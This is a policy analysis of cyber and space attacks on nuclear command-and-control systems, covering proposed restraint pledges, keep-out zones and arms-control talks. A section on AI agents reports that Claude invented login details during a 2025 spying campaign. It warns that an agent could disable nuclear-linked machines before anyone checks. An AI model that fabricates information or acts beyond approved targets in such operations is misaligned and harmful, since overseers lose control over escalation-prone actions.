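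A government can adopt Bracken's rule easily and without anyone else's agreement. Its weakness is that it classifies attacks by the attacker's intention, which the victim can't see. If a planner blinded a satellite to help conventional missiles, and nuclear forces also used that satellite, the rule would count this as a deliberate attack even though the planner did not intend to harm nuclear command. Acton calls such attacks "incidental" because the nuclear damage is a by-product. A plan therefore needs to record both what a target does for nuclear forces and why the planner wants to hit it.

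Estimates will also be less reliable than they are for civilians. A planner can count the houses near a bridge, but governments hide their nuclear links, so an estimate of no nuclear damage may only mean that the analysts don't know. Before approving an attack, leaders could ask:

1. What might this target do for the enemy's nuclear forces, and how sure are the analysts?
2. What will the enemy's officers see, and could they guess the conventional purpose?
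3. Can we stop the attack and let the link recover?
4. Who on the other side could still order a halt, and by what route?

Gartzke and Lindsay want the president and defence secretary to understand and authorise any cyber operation against nuclear command. But earlier decisions may have left them with few alternatives by then. When Acton wrote in 2019, NATO had limited forces in the Baltic states and relied on reinforcements to defend them. He expected the United States to strike deep inside Russia, including at command systems, to give the reinforcements time to arrive. A larger force in the region would provoke Moscow but make those strikes less necessary.

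### Promises to leave nuclear command alone

Perkovich, Levite and colleagues (2021), in *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability*, report the results of a long dialogue between American and Chinese experts. They considered several ways for the two countries to promise not to break into the core of each other's nuclear command:

- They could agree on a general description of what is off limits, such as command posts, warning systems, the links between them and their power supplies.
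- Each could give the other a list of protected systems.
- They could share nothing in advance, but a country that found an intruder in a core system would tell the suspected government, which would have to withdraw or explain itself.
- They could make any of these promises for peacetime only.

The Chinese participants generally welcomed the idea. They thought the United States was able and willing to attack China's command systems, and doubted that China could do the same. The American experts found the promises inadvisable or impractical. They assumed that China would start any war, did not want to give up a way of limiting Chinese missile attacks, and doubted that Beijing would keep its word.

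Each version also has a practical flaw. An attacker could use a list of protected systems to choose targets. A country that complains about an intruder reveals what it can detect and which systems it values. Spying and sabotage use much the same methods, so an intruder who gets caught can claim to have only been spying.

Notification has a precedent. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other immediately about signs of interference with their missile-warning systems or related communications if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement has no expiry date, but China is not a party to it.

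Governments would be tempted to cheat on a ban because secret access is most valuable in the war they fear most. Gartzke and Lindsay expect even a country that benefits from a ban to keep preparing in case deterrence fails. Lindsay doubts that cyber arms control can be credible, since it requires participants to promise not to lie.

In *NC3 Satellites and Strategic Stability*, published by RSIS in December 2025, Simon Cleobury and Maÿlis Mennesson propose that the major powers pledge not to target one another's nuclear command satellites. They acknowledge that governments do not identify many of these satellites, that agreeing on what counts as an attack would be hard, and that each country would have to check compliance with its own sensors. Those sensors could detect a missile destroying a satellite but might not show why a satellite had stopped transmitting. Beijing might also object that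 the pledge would mainly benefit the United States, which has the most to protect. Cleobury and Mennesson cite a tacit Cold War agreement to leave nuclear infrastructure alone, but such an agreement is hard to reconcile with Canopy Wing.

*Nuclear Command-and-Control Satellites Should Be Off Limits* (Acton and MacDonald, 2021) also proposes a rule that would be easier to check, under which other countries' satellites would stay out of a zone around each high-altitude command satellite. The zone would have a radius of 700 kilometres, according to War on the Rocks. An attacker could ignore it, but the target would have time to try to move away. At a closing speed of 100 metres per second, for example, an intruder would need almost two hours to reach the satellite from the zone's edge. The zone would not protect against lasers, jamming or network intrusion.

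19FortyFive objects that a ban on attacking nuclear satellites would require separate nuclear and conventional networks, and would ask commanders to spare systems that help the enemy fight. Separation is expensive, and Acton points out that it may also be impossible for warning systems, because when an incoming missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, sensors can't detect which one it has.

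| Promise | Could the other side detect a breach? | Temptation to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| No intrusion into core command networks | Seldom, and the intruder could blame someone else | High |
| No attacks on command satellites | Usually for a missile strike, less often for jamming or intrusion | High for a country that is losing |
| Keep-out zones | Yes, by tracking satellites | Lower, because entering the zone gives warning |
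| Approval by top leaders for any attack on nuclear command | No | Low, because leaders already want this control |

Governments can also make an attack less rewarding without relying on promises. Acton suggested putting 20 or 30 small warning sensors on satellites that serve other purposes. Each sensor would be less capable than a dedicated satellite, but the system could survive many more losses. *Modernizing space-based nuclear command, control, and communications* (Hays and Mineiro, 2024) quotes General Chance Saltzman of the US Space Force, who asked how many satellites an enemy would have to shoot down if nuclear command were spread across 400. Spreading nuclear functions this way would increase entanglement, but losing one satellite out of 400 should frighten a government much less than losing one out of four.

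### Whether AI agents can tell the links apart

A promise to spare nuclear command would also have to cover attacks by AI agents. When nuclear and conventional messages share a satellite, an agent cannot disable it for only one of them. Even if the links are separate, the agent may have little evidence of which ones are nuclear, because the messages are encrypted and the owner has tried to hide what each machine does. The agent may also be unable to distinguish a generator at a nuclear command post from any other generator.

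No public test measures how well agents distinguish nuclear machines from conventional ones. Even a good success rate might not be enough. If an agent recognises 95% of nuclear machines and a network contains ten of them, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the network's 990 conventional machines, it will spare about 50 legitimate targets, and commanders may be tempted to set the agent to flag fewer machines.

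People make such mistakes too, but an AI agent can act on one before anybody checks. Claude invented login details in the 2025 spying campaign, and an agent equally wrong about a machine's purpose could disable the machine in seconds. Perkovich and colleagues also warn that the effects of a cyber operation can spread from its intended target into core nuclear systems.

An agent would be safer if it could act only on machines that people have identified and approved, and had to stop when it encountered anything else. A president could realistically approve a list of machines, but not every step the agent takes. The restriction would make the agent much slower. That tradeoff is reasonable near nuclear command systems, although a rival could not confirm that the restriction existed.

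### The state of negotiations

In December 2025 Cleobury and Mennesson wrote that the United States, Russia and China were not discussing nuclear command systems with one another. They thought unofficial or semi-official meetings of specialists were the most realistic way to start. The three governments also disagree about how to regulate weapons in space. China and Russia have promoted a treaty since 2008, while the United States has preferred voluntary steps such as its 2022 moratorium on destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles.

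New START, which expired in February, had barred the United States and Russia from interfering with the satellites and other technical means that each used to check the other's compliance. The Shenzhen meetings in November produced a promise of talks but no agreement, so a pledge not to interfere with nuclear command is still only a proposal.

Notification and approval by top leaders would be the easiest measures to discuss first, because neither requires a government to reveal where its communications links are. Keep-out zones would take longer to negotiate. Acton and MacDonald want talks on them to begin in peacetime, since reaching agreement during a war would be nearly impossible.
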